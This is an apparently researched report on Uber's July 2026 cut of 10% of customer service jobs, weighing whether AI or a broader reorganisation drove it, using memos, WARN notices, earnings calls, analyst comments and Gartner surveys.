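# Uber's July 2026 Customer Service Job Cuts and the Role of AI

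## What Uber announced on 22 July 2026 and who was affected

Uber Technologies is an American company that runs an app for ordering car rides, restaurant meals and other deliveries. On 22 July 2026 it cut 10% of the jobs in community operations, the division that supports the app's riders, drivers, couriers, merchants and delivery customers. Uber had laid off staff before, but this was the first time it named artificial intelligence (AI) among its reasons. It did not say how many people lost their jobs, which countries they worked in or what work they did.

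Most of the AI that companies now use in customer service is built on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. An AI agent is software built on a language model that can also look up information and take actions, such as issuing a refund. Support workers are the people who answer customers' questions and complaints, though Uber's managers and job advertisements usually call them "agents" too. A contact is a request for help through any channel. An escalation happens when software passes a contact to a human, or when a support worker passes it to a more senior colleague.

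### The statement and the memo

Bloomberg reported the cuts in *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026), which the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried. An Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg by email that the company was working "to simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI". The spokesperson also said Uber had asked the division's remote employees to relocate to a hub office, one of the offices where it is concentrating its staff.

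Megha Yethadka, Uber's vice-president of global community operations, gave her staff a longer explanation in a memo the same day. Most of what Bloomberg quoted from it is about organisation. She wrote that the division had become "too complex and siloed", and that it had made some progress with AI but needed "an effective organisation to layer AI on" to get the full benefit. Her next sentence, "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes", was the one other outlets quoted.

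In the passages Bloomberg published, Yethadka presented the reorganisation as a condition for using more AI later. She did not write that software had taken over the work of the people who were leaving. A company could cut jobs for that reason whether its AI was already replacing people or was handling no more contacts in July than in June, so the memo does not show whether AI had already replaced any of Uber's staff.

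Two news outlets tied the cut more directly to AI than Uber's spokesperson did. Moon (2026), in *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*, an article for the technology site Engadget, wrote that Uber made the cut "in favor of using AI". The Next Web ran *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs* (2026) under a headline stating that Uber "blames AI". In the email, the spokesperson listed AI last of three aims, after simpler operations and in-person work, and used the word "embrace".

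### What community operations does

Uber's job advertisements are the best public descriptions of the division. In an advertisement for team leads, Uber describes contact centres, called Centers of Excellence, that run around the clock and serve riders, drivers, couriers and people ordering food. The team leads coach the support workers there and give them feedback. One front-line job, advertised as *Customer Support Specialist* on an Illinois state job site, is in Chicago and pays a fixed hourly wage. Employees in these teams answer customers' written online requests, and some also help people in person.

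In an undated post about its offices in the Philippines, Uber said its Manila centre had over 1,000 community operations employees and was one of its largest in the world. That centre opened in 2015, and Uber runs another in Pampanga, near Clark.

Many people in the division do not answer contacts. Karpis (2025), in *How Uber is Leveraging GenAI for 'Zero Touch' and 'One Touch'*, interviewed Hadley Ferguson, the director of global content for community operations, who led a team of more than 200. Her team writes the help articles that customers read in the app, the guidance that support workers follow, and material for Uber's AI systems. Support workers can move into this work, as her colleague Peter Tu did some years after joining Uber as a support specialist. The division also has an analytics team, which guides its decisions and gives its leaders tools, according to *コミュニティ運営*, the Japanese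 edition of Uber's careers page on community operations.

Other Uber staff manage the contractors. Uber buys much of its support from outside firms, which is called business process outsourcing, or BPO. Outsourced support workers are employed by these firms and are not counted among Uber's employees. In one job advertisement, Uber sought a specialist to work alongside community operations and oversee how contractors train their people. In another, Uber described a Global Support Organization that "partners with" community operations and manages the outsourcing firms across many markets and languages. That wording makes it unclear whether Uber counts the Global Support Organization as part of community operations, and so whether the 10% cut applied to it.

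The phrase "customer service jobs" therefore covers head-office analysts as well as people answering complaints in Manila. Uber would most likely have cut managers and coordinators if it mainly wanted to remove complexity, and front-line staff if it mainly wanted software to answer customers. It did not publish a breakdown by role, which would be strong evidence of its main aim.

Yethadka's complaint about fragmentation has some support from before the layoff. In *How Uber creates a unified knowledge ecosystem with generative AI*, a customer story by Writer, which sells AI software to Uber, Ferguson recalled how colleagues first looked at uses for generative AI in early 2023. Her team found that the support material such a system would draw on was "extremely fragmented and decentralized", with around five million items spread over five to ten platforms. Ferguson was helping a supplier to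 advertise, so she had a reason to describe a problem that its product could solve. But she had no layoff to justify, and she described much the same obstacle as Yethadka did in 2026. Her remarks concern documents and do not show that the division had too many people.

### The order to move to a hub office

The relocation request applied to people who kept their jobs but had been working from home. Samfiru Tumarkin LLP's *Uber Cutting Customer Service Jobs in 2026, Calling Staff Back to Offices* (2026), a notice by a Canadian employment law firm, reported that they were asked to move to a city with an Uber office and work there three days a week. The spokesperson told Bloomberg that the request followed from Uber's existing return-to-office mandate.

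Uber also called remote staff in other divisions back to the office. When it cut human resources staff in June, it told some of those with earlier permission to work remotely to return (Allwork.Space, 2026). By September the policy applied almost everywhere in the company. *Building a simpler, faster Uber*, a memo from chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi (2026) to all employees, said that global teams would gather in New York and San Francisco, regional teams in regional hubs, and local teams in a hub for their country, with only about 1% of employees remaining remote. AI in customer service is a poor explanation for this part of the July announcement, since Uber asked the same of staff whose work had nothing to do with answering customers.

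An order to relocate can also shrink a workforce, because some people cannot move for family reasons or because of the cost, and they may resign or lose their jobs later. Those departures would be in addition to the 10%. Bloomberg's report does not include the number of remote employees in the division, a deadline for moving, or what Uber would do about people who refused.

### Layoff notices in California

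The only official records of the July cut that have surfaced come from California. The US federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 calendar days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. States keep these notices, and several websites collect them.

According to LayoffTracker's *Uber Technologies Inc*, Uber filed a notice on 22 July, the day of the announcement, for the permanent layoff of 26 employees at 1655 3rd Street in San Francisco. LayoffTracker lists another notice from the same day for 14 remote employees assigned to that address. One more employee, at 1725 3rd Street, brings the total to 41, according to WARN Firehose's *Uber Layoffs & WARN Notices*. WARN Firehose's search is imprecise and also returns businesses whose names merely contain "uber", such as Auberge du Soleil in the Napa Valley, but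 its counts of Uber's own notices and affected workers in 2026 match LayoffTracker's.

All 41 layoffs took effect on 21 September. Neither tracker lists a division, so only the date and press coverage link the layoffs to community operations. *Visa to Lay Off Nearly 7% of Its Workforce* (Wright, 2026), a Los Angeles Times article on several Californian employers, reported the 41 layoffs together with the customer service cut and quoted Yethadka's memo to explain them. Wright counted three San Francisco offices, but one of the three entries is for remote staff.

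About a third of the 41 worked remotely. Uber filed their notice on the day it announced the relocation policy, so they probably lost their jobs in the cut and not by declining to move. San Francisco is one of the two cities where Khosrowshahi wants Uber's global teams, so the 41 were more likely central staff than people answering contacts all day. This is a guess based on location, and job titles could prove it wrong.

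Forty-one is clearly a minimum. LayoffTracker's *Uber Technologies Inc layoffs in 2026* lists Uber notices that year only from California, not from Illinois, where Uber has advertised for support workers. But the law applies to plant closings and mass layoffs, and an employer can dismiss a few people in each of many places without reaching that threshold. American notices also don't cover jobs in Manila. Samfiru Tumarkin LLP could not establish whether anyone had lost a job in Canada, where Uber had more than 3,100 workers according to LinkedIn.

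Uber disclosed nothing about severance pay either, or about talks with employees' representatives, which some countries require before a group dismissal. Khosrowshahi wrote in his memo on the September layoffs that Uber would follow the local process in such countries before notifying people. The published parts of the July statement and memo contain no similar line, so the July cut may still have been incomplete in some places when Uber announced it.

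### How many jobs were 10%

Uber does not disclose the size of its customer service operation, as Bloomberg noted, so the percentage cannot be converted into a number of jobs. *Uber to lay off 10% of staff in biggest cuts since COVID* (Sriram, Reuters, 2 September 2026) cites the annual report's company-wide total of about 34,000 employees at the end of 2025. Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026) cites a later filing that put the total at about 36,600 on 30 June 2026. Neither total includes drivers. Uber treats its roughly 10 million drivers as independent contractors, according to The Next Web's *Uber cuts nearly a quarter of its HR division*.

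Writer's page puts Uber's support network at about 40,000 "support agents", but many of them must work for other companies. Uber had 34,000 employees at the end of 2025, so even if all of them had worked in support, at least 6,000 of the agents would have had to be outsourced. The real number must be much higher, because Uber's employees also include engineers, lawyers and others outside support. Uber's *Vendor Management Specialist*, an advertisement for a job monitoring its contractors, mentions "tens of thousands of BPO agents". Taking a tenth of the 40,000 would therefore be a misleading way to estimate how many people lost their jobs.

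So the two figures describe different groups. Writer counted everyone who answers Uber's customers, including people employed by contractors. Uber's 10% was a share of the jobs in one of its own divisions, which excludes contractors' staff but includes people Writer didn't count, such as analysts and the content team. Writer's number is also a couple of years old. Its page is undated, but in it Ferguson says she has been at Uber for eleven years, and by January 2025 she was telling Karpis it was twelve.

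The July cut can't have been 4,000 either. In September Uber laid off about 3,300 people across the company, which Sriram reported was its largest cut since May 2020, so the July cut must have been smaller. This implies only that community operations had fewer than 33,000 employees, which was already likely given the size of Uber's payroll.

Comparing Uber's staff totals before and after July does not narrow down how many jobs it cut that month. Khosrowshahi wrote that September's cut of 3,300 was "about 10%" of staff, but he was probably rounding up from 9%, which is its share of the 36,600 people Uber employed at the end of June. If 3,300 was exactly 10%, Uber had 33,000 staff by September, 3,600 fewer than at the end of June, and a July loss of that size would have been bigger than the September cut.

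If the Manila centre is still as large as it was when Uber wrote about it, that centre and the content team together suggest that community operations has at least 1,200 people and that the cut is at least 120 or so. The true figure should be well above that, because Uber has other centres and teams. For the cut to exceed 1,000, community operations would need more than 10,000 employees, over a quarter of Uber's workforce. That is possible, but a number in the hundreds seems more likely, though the public evidence does not establish it.

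When Uber cut 23% of its human resources division in June, it said the cuts affected less than 1% of its global staff, which means fewer than about 340 people. It did not give a similar upper limit for the July cuts.

### Whether outsourced support workers lost their jobs

The July announcement, as Bloomberg and The Next Web reported it, does not concern the contractors. Yethadka addressed her memo to her own division, the spokesperson referred to jobs within Uber's operations, and the California notices cover Uber's direct employees.

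Outsourced support workers were not necessarily safe. A company that needs less outside help can order fewer hours from a contractor or let a contract run out, without laying off anyone itself. The contractor then decides whether to move its workers to another client or dismiss them, and any layoff notice carries the contractor's name. Uber's *Vendor Management Specialist*, an advertisement for a similar job in the Global Support Organization, lists automating workflows and building strong relationships with the outsourcing firms among that team's aims. If AI is taking over support contacts at Uber, the effect could well appear first among the tens of thousands of people who work for contractors, and the 10% figure for cuts in the division would not include them.

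### The cuts of May 2020

Uber had made a far larger cut in customer support six years earlier, which it did not attribute to AI. On 6 May 2020, after demand for rides collapsed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Uber announced that it would cut about 3,700 jobs, mainly in customer support and recruiting. Support staff had less work because fewer trips led to fewer complaints, and recruiters had less because Uber had stopped hiring in March, according to Fortune (2020). Fortune also reported that Khosrowshahi warned staff to expect more "difficult adjustments" within two weeks.

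A second round of cuts came on 18 May 2020. KQED's *Uber Cuts 3,000 Jobs in Second Wave of Layoffs* reported that it reached almost every department and that Uber would close or merge 45 offices. The two rounds together eliminated 6,700 jobs, nearly a quarter of the staff. Uber also shut AI Labs, the research group it had set up in 2016 (Fortune, 2020), in the same month that it cut support workers.

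The 2020 figures give a rough sense of scale for the later cut. If 6,700 jobs were nearly a quarter of the workforce, Uber had about 27,000 employees, and the first round alone removed around 14% of them. Most of the 3,700 jobs cut in that round were in support and recruiting, so those teams must have employed thousands of people between them. It is unknown how much community operations grew again afterwards.

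The earlier layoffs are also better documented. Uber gave the number of jobs cut in each round, and US layoff notices give some of the locations. Kadoa's *Uber Technologies Layoffs & WARN Notices* lists 283 workers in Phoenix, Arizona, on 7 May 2020 and 167 in Palo Alto, California, on 18 May, but does not give their occupations. Outsiders could relate the support jobs lost in 2020 to a fall in the number of trips, using Uber's announcement. In 2026 Uber gave a percentage and three aims, but did not say how many jobs it was cutting or how much work AI had taken on.

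## What Uber said about AI and jobs during 2026

Uber's managers did not always connect staffing to AI in 2026. In May they said that AI would slow hiring. In June they cut nearly a quarter of the jobs in human resources and said AI had nothing to do with it. The community operations cut followed in July. In September they cut about 10% of jobs across the whole company, and Khosrowshahi explained that decision without mentioning AI.

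### The AI budget

In April, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli, told the technology news site The Information that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*. Sriram wrote that the budget covered AI in general, while The Next Web, citing Fortune, wrote that it was for AI coding and ran out in four months after Uber gave engineers incentives to use AI tools. The second account is more specific and fits with the engineers' heavy use of the tools. Nearly 95% of them used the tools every month, and AI generated close to 70% of the code that Uber adopted. None of these reports gives a dollar figure for the budget.

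The overspending therefore probably came from software development, so it is weak evidence about AI in customer service. It could still have affected support workers' jobs, because a company with a larger AI bill may employ fewer people to save money, even in departments where AI does none of the work.

Axios reported that Uber's total AI spending had been stable since April, although weekly requests to AI agents had grown 9.4 times since February. To control costs, Uber sent simpler tasks to cheaper models, showed engineers the running cost of each session, and limited sessions to 400,000 tokens, the pieces of text that language models process and suppliers charge for. With the same model, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by nearly 34% from its April peak. By August, Neppalli was saying that the "tokenmaxxing" era, when companies wanted their staff to use as much AI as possible, was ending.

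Uber's AI spending had therefore been steady for about three months when the company cut jobs in community operations. Rising AI costs are a poor explanation for the cuts, although spending had settled at a higher level than Uber originally planned.

### Slower hiring from May

On 6 May, Khosrowshahi told investment analysts on the first-quarter results call that slower growth in headcount would offset Uber's rising investment in AI tools. According to the transcript, Uber's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he was answering John Colantuoni of the investment bank Jefferies, who had asked whether AI was supplementing Uber's existing processes or replacing them. Khosrowshahi said that lawyers, marketers and developers at Uber were all taking up the tools. He thought that if every employee could get 20% more done, or even 100% more, it was well worth hiring fewer people and spending more on AI.

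Balaji Krishnamurthy, the chief financial officer, added that Uber had set its 2026 budgets in November and had underestimated how much AI tools could do. Uber raised its AI budget after new models came out in December. He too said the company was trading off this spending against additional staff.

Neither of them was talking about dismissing anyone, and most of Khosrowshahi's evidence came from software engineering. He said that each engineer was completing more code changes than before and that autonomous agents were producing about 10% of the code Uber adopted. The 70% figure in The Next Web's article probably also includes code that engineers wrote with AI's help.

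Although Uber slowed its hiring, its staff still increased by nearly 8% in the first six months of the year. Its business was growing faster. In Uber's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Khosrowshahi reported that gross bookings, roughly the total value of what customers order through the app, had risen by more than 21% from a year earlier. The hiring slowdown was relative to Uber's own plans, which it did not publish, so outsiders can't calculate how many people it decided not to hire.

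### The human resources cut in June

On 11 May Uber promoted Jill Hazelbaker to president and put her in charge of its People and Places division, which handles recruitment, human resources, offices and company culture. About three weeks later she cut 23% of the division's jobs, many of them senior. An Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg that the cut was unrelated to AI. According to Digital Today, Uber confirmed at the same time that it had limited employees' use of AI agents.

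In her memo, as quoted by The Next Web, Hazelbaker complained of overlapping responsibilities, unclear ownership, and teams working too far from the businesses they supported. Khosrowshahi wrote separately that the changes would make the people team more effective.

The denial is believable if it means that software did not replace human resources staff. Uber had no obvious reason to conceal such a replacement, since its executives had praised AI's effect on productivity to investors a month before. But Uber had also said that AI was one reason it was hiring less, and a company that hires fewer people needs fewer recruiters. AI could therefore have contributed to the June cut even if it did none of the recruiters' work. Uber never made this connection, and in June it was still advertising more than 800 jobs, including some to develop its robotaxi partnerships, so recruiters still had plenty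 to do.

### The August earnings call

Human resources trade publications disagreed about AI's part in the July cut. HCAMag's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service staff to ‘embrace’ AI* presented the cut as one Uber had directly attributed to its AI plans. HRKatha wrote that Uber had tied the layoffs to operational efficiency more broadly and that AI was enabling the change. Yethadka had written nearly the reverse in her memo, that the reorganisation would enable Uber to use AI.

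Two weeks later, in Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) of 5 August, Krishnamurthy told investors that the company was still hiring less than it had planned. He attributed this partly to AI-related productivity gains and partly to efforts to organise the company better. He did not mention the July layoffs.

Colantuoni then asked on the call what had allowed Uber to add fewer people than planned, and how it decided whether to reinvest the savings or keep them as profit. He also asked about the regulation of driverless cars. In the transcript, Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi answers the question about regulation and Krishnamurthy, the finance chief, answers the one about staff, so the remarks on customer support that followed are Krishnamurthy's.

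Krishnamurthy divided his answer into AI and what he called organisational effectiveness. On AI, he started with engineers. Nearly all of them were using AI coding tools, and by Uber's current measure each was producing twice as much code, which had at least allowed it to slow engineering hiring. He then called customer support "a clear area" where Uber should be able to raise the quality of its help and reduce the cost. Marketing was another area of investment. He expected all of this to moderate the pace of hiring. (At one point the transcript has him saying that AI would moderate "head count reductions", but the rest of the answer makes it fairly clear that he meant additions.)

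His evidence was much weaker for support than for engineering. He had a measurement for engineers, though he warned that it needed careful interpretation, but for support he said only what Uber "should be able to" do and gave no figures for cost, quality or the share of contacts AI was resolving. If AI had already replaced a tenth of the division, this would have been a natural time to tell investors, who would have welcomed the lower costs.

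Krishnamurthy did not mention job cuts until he discussed organisational effectiveness. He said Uber reviewed the structure of its organisations from time to time and had cut headcount by about 10% to 20% in "a couple of organizations" "through the quarter". He called the savings "modest in the grand scheme of things" and did not name the organisations.

The range roughly matches the two cuts Uber had announced, 23% in the people division and 10% in community operations. If Krishnamurthy, Uber's finance chief, had these in mind, he was treating the July cut as an organisational matter rather than a result of AI. But the quarter under discussion ended on 30 June, three weeks before the July cut, so he may have been referring to a smaller cut that Uber never announced. He may equally have been speaking loosely about the months leading up to the call.

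Khosrowshahi gave one example of AI doing support work in the written remarks. He said Uber was "beginning to see" an AI agent in English-speaking markets use its mapping and GPS tools to reconstruct a trip, investigate the route and settle some fare disputes from start to finish. He did not say how many disputes the agent handled. The example shows that by August Uber had software completing a task that support workers would otherwise do, but not how many of those workers Uber no longer needed.

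### More trips and fewer support staff

Uber was cutting its support division while the business that generates support work was growing. Trips, which include deliveries, rose 18% in the second quarter from a year earlier, and gross bookings rose 22% to $58.0 billion. A record 10.2 million drivers and couriers, who also need support, earned money through the app. During the layoffs of May 2020, Uber's business had been shrinking.

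If community operations had otherwise kept the same number of employees over the year, a 10% cut combined with 18% more trips would leave each remaining employee with about 31% more trips to support. The division may have hired people earlier in the year, which would make the increase smaller. Uber could handle the extra work by using AI, giving more work to contractors, or preventing some of the problems that lead people to ask for help. If the people who left were mainly managers and coordinators, the number of contacts each support worker handled might not have changed.

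Financial distress does not explain Uber's 2026 layoffs. Operating income rose by 30% to $1.9 billion in the second quarter. *Uber plans 10% workforce reduction as revenue and profit rise* (Mishra, 2026) reported an even larger increase in net income, of 76.7%, but much of that quarter's net income came from a $1.6 billion gain in the value of Uber's holdings in other companies. Over twelve months, Uber generated just over $10 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment.

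### The company-wide cut in September

On 2 September Uber announced that it would cut about 10% of all its jobs, or around 3,300. The 10% figure in July covered only community operations.

Khosrowshahi explained the decision in a memo to all employees. Uber's top line had nearly tripled in a little over five years, he wrote, and the growth had produced too many layers of management and too much coordination between teams. Employees had complained in surveys that debates took too long and it was unclear who could make a decision. Uber was therefore removing jobs that consisted mainly of coordination. It cut the number of employees seven or more levels below the chief executive by 20%, and nearly halved the number of "micro-teams", where a manager had only one or two people. It also merged three delivery operations teams, for restaurants, shops and direct deliveries.

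The memo does not mention AI, as Axios and Sriram pointed out at the time. Sriram contrasted Khosrowshahi with other technology executives who had blamed AI for their layoffs that year.

Uber did not break down the September cut by division, so it is not clear whether it affected community operations. Khosrowshahi did not list the division among the teams that Uber was merging, and neither Axios nor Sriram reported losses there. But Khosrowshahi said Uber was removing management layers across the company, and a large support division has many managers. He also wrote that it was better to make "one big shift" than several small ones, although Uber had made two smaller cuts in the previous three months. He may have considered the cuts to the people division and community operations complete, or Uber may have cut those divisions again.

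With the September cut, Uber appears to have gone from hiring more slowly to reversing the year's hiring within a few months. It added about 2,600 employees in the first half of the year, while its executives were saying that AI allowed them to hire less. Removing 3,300 from the 36,600 employees it had at the end of June leaves about 33,300, slightly fewer than at the end of 2025. This rough estimate ignores people who joined or left over the summer, including those Uber laid off in July. Uber explained the September cut entirely by its structure and priorities.

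### Robotaxis and the use of the savings

Khosrowshahi wrote in a September memo that Uber would reinvest the savings in growth, innovation and the capabilities that would matter most in the coming years. Semafor's *Uber to cut 10% of corporate roles in bid to get ‘faster’* (2026) reported that the money would go into autonomous driving. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth*, described the company as making room for robotaxis. The memo was less specific and listed "the autonomous future" as one of several opportunities, along with drivers, merchants and Uber's existing businesses.

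A few days later he described a different use for the money. *Uber’s CEO says cutting 3,300 corporate jobs could help lower the price* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 14 September that Khosrowshahi had told a Goldman Sachs conference that Uber would put the savings into lower prices, a better selection and its growth programme. At the same event he said that AI had partly led to "real tailwinds as it relates to productivity", though he had left AI out of his explanation for the layoffs.

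Robotaxis are likely to put more pressure on Uber's finances than support costs. The company expects to commit over $10 billion in the coming years to vehicles, infrastructure and stakes in robotaxi developers. Sriram described this spending as a defence against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which carries some of its passengers through Uber's app but has been entering new cities without Uber. Adam Ballantyne, an analyst at Cambiar Investors, which owns Uber shares, told Sriram that a robotaxi business needs a different type of employee from one built around human drivers, and has fewer of the costs and management layers that come with drivers.

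Khosrowshahi said on the August call that driverless cars still accounted for less than 0.5% of Uber's trips. That is too few to have reduced the need for people who help drivers, so Uber's robotaxi plans are relevant to the layoffs mainly as a reason to save money. AI drives these cars, but that is a separate matter from whether a language model can answer customers' complaints.

The summer's smaller cuts would have paid for little of the $10 billion programme. They affected a few hundred jobs, and Krishnamurthy had called the savings from a couple of organisations modest. September's cut of 3,300 jobs would save more, though Uber did not publish an estimate of the savings.

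### The third-quarter results

Uber published its next results on 4 November. According to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, trips rose 16% from a year earlier, to 4.1 billion. Uber's adjusted operating income, which leaves out certain costs, rose 38% to $2.3 billion.

That increase is not evidence that the layoffs were saving money. Adjusted operating income had already risen by 40% in the second quarter, before the July and September cuts. The third quarter ended only four weeks after the September announcement, and the July layoffs in California did not take effect until 21 September, so any substantial savings would show up later.

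The summary does not list a restructuring charge, which is the cost of severance and similar payments, or any figures for the cost of customer support or the results of using AI in it. It is only a few lines long, so it may have left these out. Severance may explain part of the increase in the difference between Uber's two measures of operating income. Operating income under standard accounting rules was $1.4 billion, about $0.9 billion below the adjusted figure, compared with a difference of about $0.2 billion in the second quarter. Companies usually exclude severance from adjusted results, but they often exclude legal settlements too. The difference alone is therefore not enough to work out the cost of the September cut, let alone the smaller one in July.

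*Uber Earnings* (Szumski, 2026), an analyst's note from the investment research firm Morningstar, covered the growth of deliveries, a shortage of drivers outside the United States and the uncertain economics of robotaxis. Uber expected to have 700 driverless vehicles on its platform by the end of the year. The note did not discuss the layoffs or AI in customer service, which is understandable if the savings were as modest as Krishnamurthy said.

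Uber also announced that Hazelbaker, who had carried out the June cut, would step down on 30 November for an opportunity outside the company.

### The three memos compared

News outlets published parts of the June and July memos, and Uber published the full September memo on its website. The memos' wording is similar enough to compare side by side.

| Cut | Problem | Aim | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
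| June: 23% of the people division | "Too complex and fragmented"; unclear ownership | A more effective people team, closer to the businesses it supports | None in the published passages; a spokesperson denied any link |
| July: 10% of community operations | "Too complex and siloed"; fragmented processes | An effective organisation to which Uber can add AI | Yes, as something the reorganisation would make possible |
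| September: about 10% of the whole company | Too many layers; "more fragmented ownership" | Faster decisions, and savings to reinvest | None |

Three executives at different levels of the company described almost the same problem within about three months, and in each case Uber also told remote employees to return to an office. Krishnamurthy said in August that organisational effectiveness had been one of the company's themes that year. These facts suggest that the July cut was part of a wider programme that Uber was applying division by division, and that Yethadka adapted a common explanation to her own division by adding AI.

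The size of the cuts also supports the reading that AI was mainly a label for a general reorganisation, one that sounded more forward-looking than removing managers. Uber cut 23% of one division and about 10% of the entire company without giving AI as a reason. It evidently did not need AI to justify a 10% cut, and community operations might have lost about as many jobs in a year when Uber had no new AI to introduce.

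Uber did not attribute all of its 2026 job cuts to AI. Khosrowshahi did not cite AI for the September cut, although that cut was the largest and attracted the most attention, which made it the obvious occasion to mention AI if the aim was simply to impress investors. In June the company had denied that AI was involved. Uber gave AI as a reason only in customer service, the division where a language model could plausibly do much of the daily work. In August, Krishnamurthy also named customer support as an area where Uber was investing in AI and expected to reduce costs. These facts make it more likely that Yethadka meant what she wrote and that preparing the division for AI was a real aim.

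Citing AI only for the customer support cuts doesn't prove that Uber was sincere, because support is also where the public would most readily believe that explanation. But that doesn't explain why Uber didn't cite AI for cuts in engineering, where it had claimed far larger gains from the technology. Some of September's cuts probably fell on engineering, since Khosrowshahi merged teams there, and he could easily have argued that a doubling of code per engineer meant Uber needed fewer engineers.

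Yethadka may have been sincere about AI even if it didn't determine how many jobs she cut. Her memo is consistent with a division that, like the rest of Uber, had too many layers, and whose managers also wanted to rebuild it so that software could do more of the work. In that case, the July layoffs would mostly be a result of the reorganisation, and AI would affect jobs later, as Uber replaced fewer of the support workers who left or bought fewer hours from its contractors. Krishnamurthy's forecast of lower support costs fits this sequence, because he was describing savings that Uber still expected to make.

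## Reactions, and the surveys and job statistics that bear on them

Most of the published reactions to the July cut came from industry analysts and the trade press, who generally doubted that AI was already doing the work of the people who left. Uber has published nothing that would show whether it was. Surveys of other companies and American job statistics offer some evidence of how plausible that doubt is.

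### Analysts, the trade press and investors

Two analysts, Kathy Ross of Gartner and Kate Leggett of Forrester, commented at length in emails to CX Dive, a trade publication on customer service. Both firms sell research and advice to companies. Ross warned against connecting Uber's job cuts with the current success of its AI. She thought Uber was restructuring so that it could succeed with AI later, and she said other companies needed to prepare too. She was interpreting the memo as an outsider, and her evidence was Yethadka's remark about fragmented processes.

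Leggett was harsher about companies in general but more careful about Uber. CX Dive summarised her view as that companies use AI as an excuse for large layoffs. In the email itself, she suggested they might do this because they hired too many people during the pandemic or need to move money from staff to infrastructure. But she said she didn't know the particulars of Uber's customer service organisation, so her comment is a suspicion about such layoffs in general.

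Her pandemic explanation doesn't fit Uber very well, because the company laid off staff in May 2020, though it may have hired too many people in the recovery. The explanation that Uber is moving money away from staff is more plausible, given its spending on AI and its plans for robotaxis.

CX Today, a trade site for contact centres, also thought Uber was reducing complexity to prepare for automation, but it repeated both analysts' comments, so it is not really a third opinion. It also warned that AI performs poorly when help articles are inconsistent, customer data sits in several systems, or the route to a human is unclear, and that a company that dismisses support workers before fixing these problems may end up with worse service.

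Uber's shares barely moved in after-hours trading, according to The Next Web. That isn't surprising, because the savings were probably small. If Uber cut 500 jobs that cost $100,000 a year each (both numbers are illustrative), it would save $50 million a year, compared with operating income of $1.9 billion in the second quarter alone. The muted reaction also suggests that mentioning AI did not immediately raise the share price.

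### Staff, unions, drivers and riders

Very few reactions are available from the people the cut affected most. The articles in The Next Web, HCAMag, CX Dive and CX Today don't quote anyone who lost a job, or any union, driver, courier or rider. Some may have responded in local news or on social media.

The absence of drivers and riders from the business press is weak evidence that they didn't mind the cuts. They would notice a change only if help became slower or worse, which could take months.

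CX Dive found that people often complained about Uber's customer service on Trustpilot, a customer review site. These comments are anecdotes, and people who have had a bad experience have more reason to write a review. Customers also often cannot tell whether software or a person handled their complaint. CX Dive looked at the site within days of the announcement, too early for the comments to reflect the job cuts.

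### The AI washing charge

AI washing means attributing job cuts to AI when a company made them mainly for other reasons. Leggett's comment comes close to accusing Uber of this, and The Next Web noted that "AI efficiency" can be a tidy label for ordinary cost-cutting, but nobody in the coverage made the accusation directly.

The charge is true only if Uber would have cut about as many of these jobs without any plans for AI, and still gave AI as the reason. This does not require Uber to have lied, because a manager can sincerely believe that a reorganisation is about AI even when the company would have carried it out anyway.

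It is less clear than the headlines imply whether Uber offered AI as the explanation for the cut. HCAMag wrote that Uber had cited AI efficiency as the "primary driver," which goes further than the spokesperson's email or the published parts of the memo. Still, Uber chose to mention AI when it could have left it out of the announcement, as it did in June.

The best reply to the charge is that a company can cut jobs because of AI before the AI works. Suppose Uber wants software to settle most fare disputes in two years, and decides it can't build this while a dozen teams each keep their own refund rules. It merges the teams and dismisses some of the managers. No software has replaced those managers, but they would still have their jobs if Uber had no plans for AI. The same is true of someone dismissed to free up money for AI. On this view, Ross can be right that the cut doesn't reflect AI's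 success even if AI was a reason for it, as Uber says.

This reply is sound, but almost any reorganisation could be defended in the same way. Leggett partly supported it, saying that every AI project she knew of started with a clean-up of old technology, data, knowledge and processes. But someone has to do that work, such as deciding which of two contradictory help articles is correct, and the people who know are often the ones who have been there longest. To justify cutting 10% of jobs because of untidy processes, Uber would also need to show that the number of teams or managers was causing the problem. Yethadka's word "siloed" suggests that she thought so, but the published parts of her memo contain no example.

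Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, and the labour-market data company Lightcast want employers' plans to name the work that AI changes. Uber's published statements in July did not name any such work. Two weeks later, Khosrowshahi gave the example of an AI agent settling fare disputes, but he did not connect it to the layoffs.

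### Surveys of customer service managers

Gartner has asked customer service managers at least twice whether AI is replacing support workers. In October 2025 it surveyed 321 customer service and support leaders, and 20% said they had reduced staffing because of AI (Gartner, 2025). Another 55% said that staff numbers were stable while they served more customers. In 42% of organisations, managers were hiring for new jobs focused on AI.

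Gartner surveyed 275 leaders in July and August 2026, as Uber was making its cut. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reported that 21% had reduced the number of human support workers because of AI. That share had hardly changed in about nine months, although surveys this small could miss a change of several points. Organisations that had made reductions cut an average of 16.7% of the workforce, but this average comes from only about 58 organisations.

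If the other 79% cut no jobs because of AI, these figures imply an average reduction of about 3.5% across everyone surveyed. That is noticeable, but it would leave most contact centre jobs in place. Uber's 10% cut would be fairly ordinary for a company among the 21% that did cut jobs because of AI, so its size is no reason to doubt that AI was involved.

Managers expected much larger reductions than they have made so far. In the autumn 2025 survey, over 80% of organisations expected to reduce their number of support workers, according to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025). In an April release, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% of organisations had carried out or were planning AI-driven layoffs of front-line staff by early 2027. An organisation that shrinks its workforce by not replacing people who leave might count in the 80% but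 not in the 31%.

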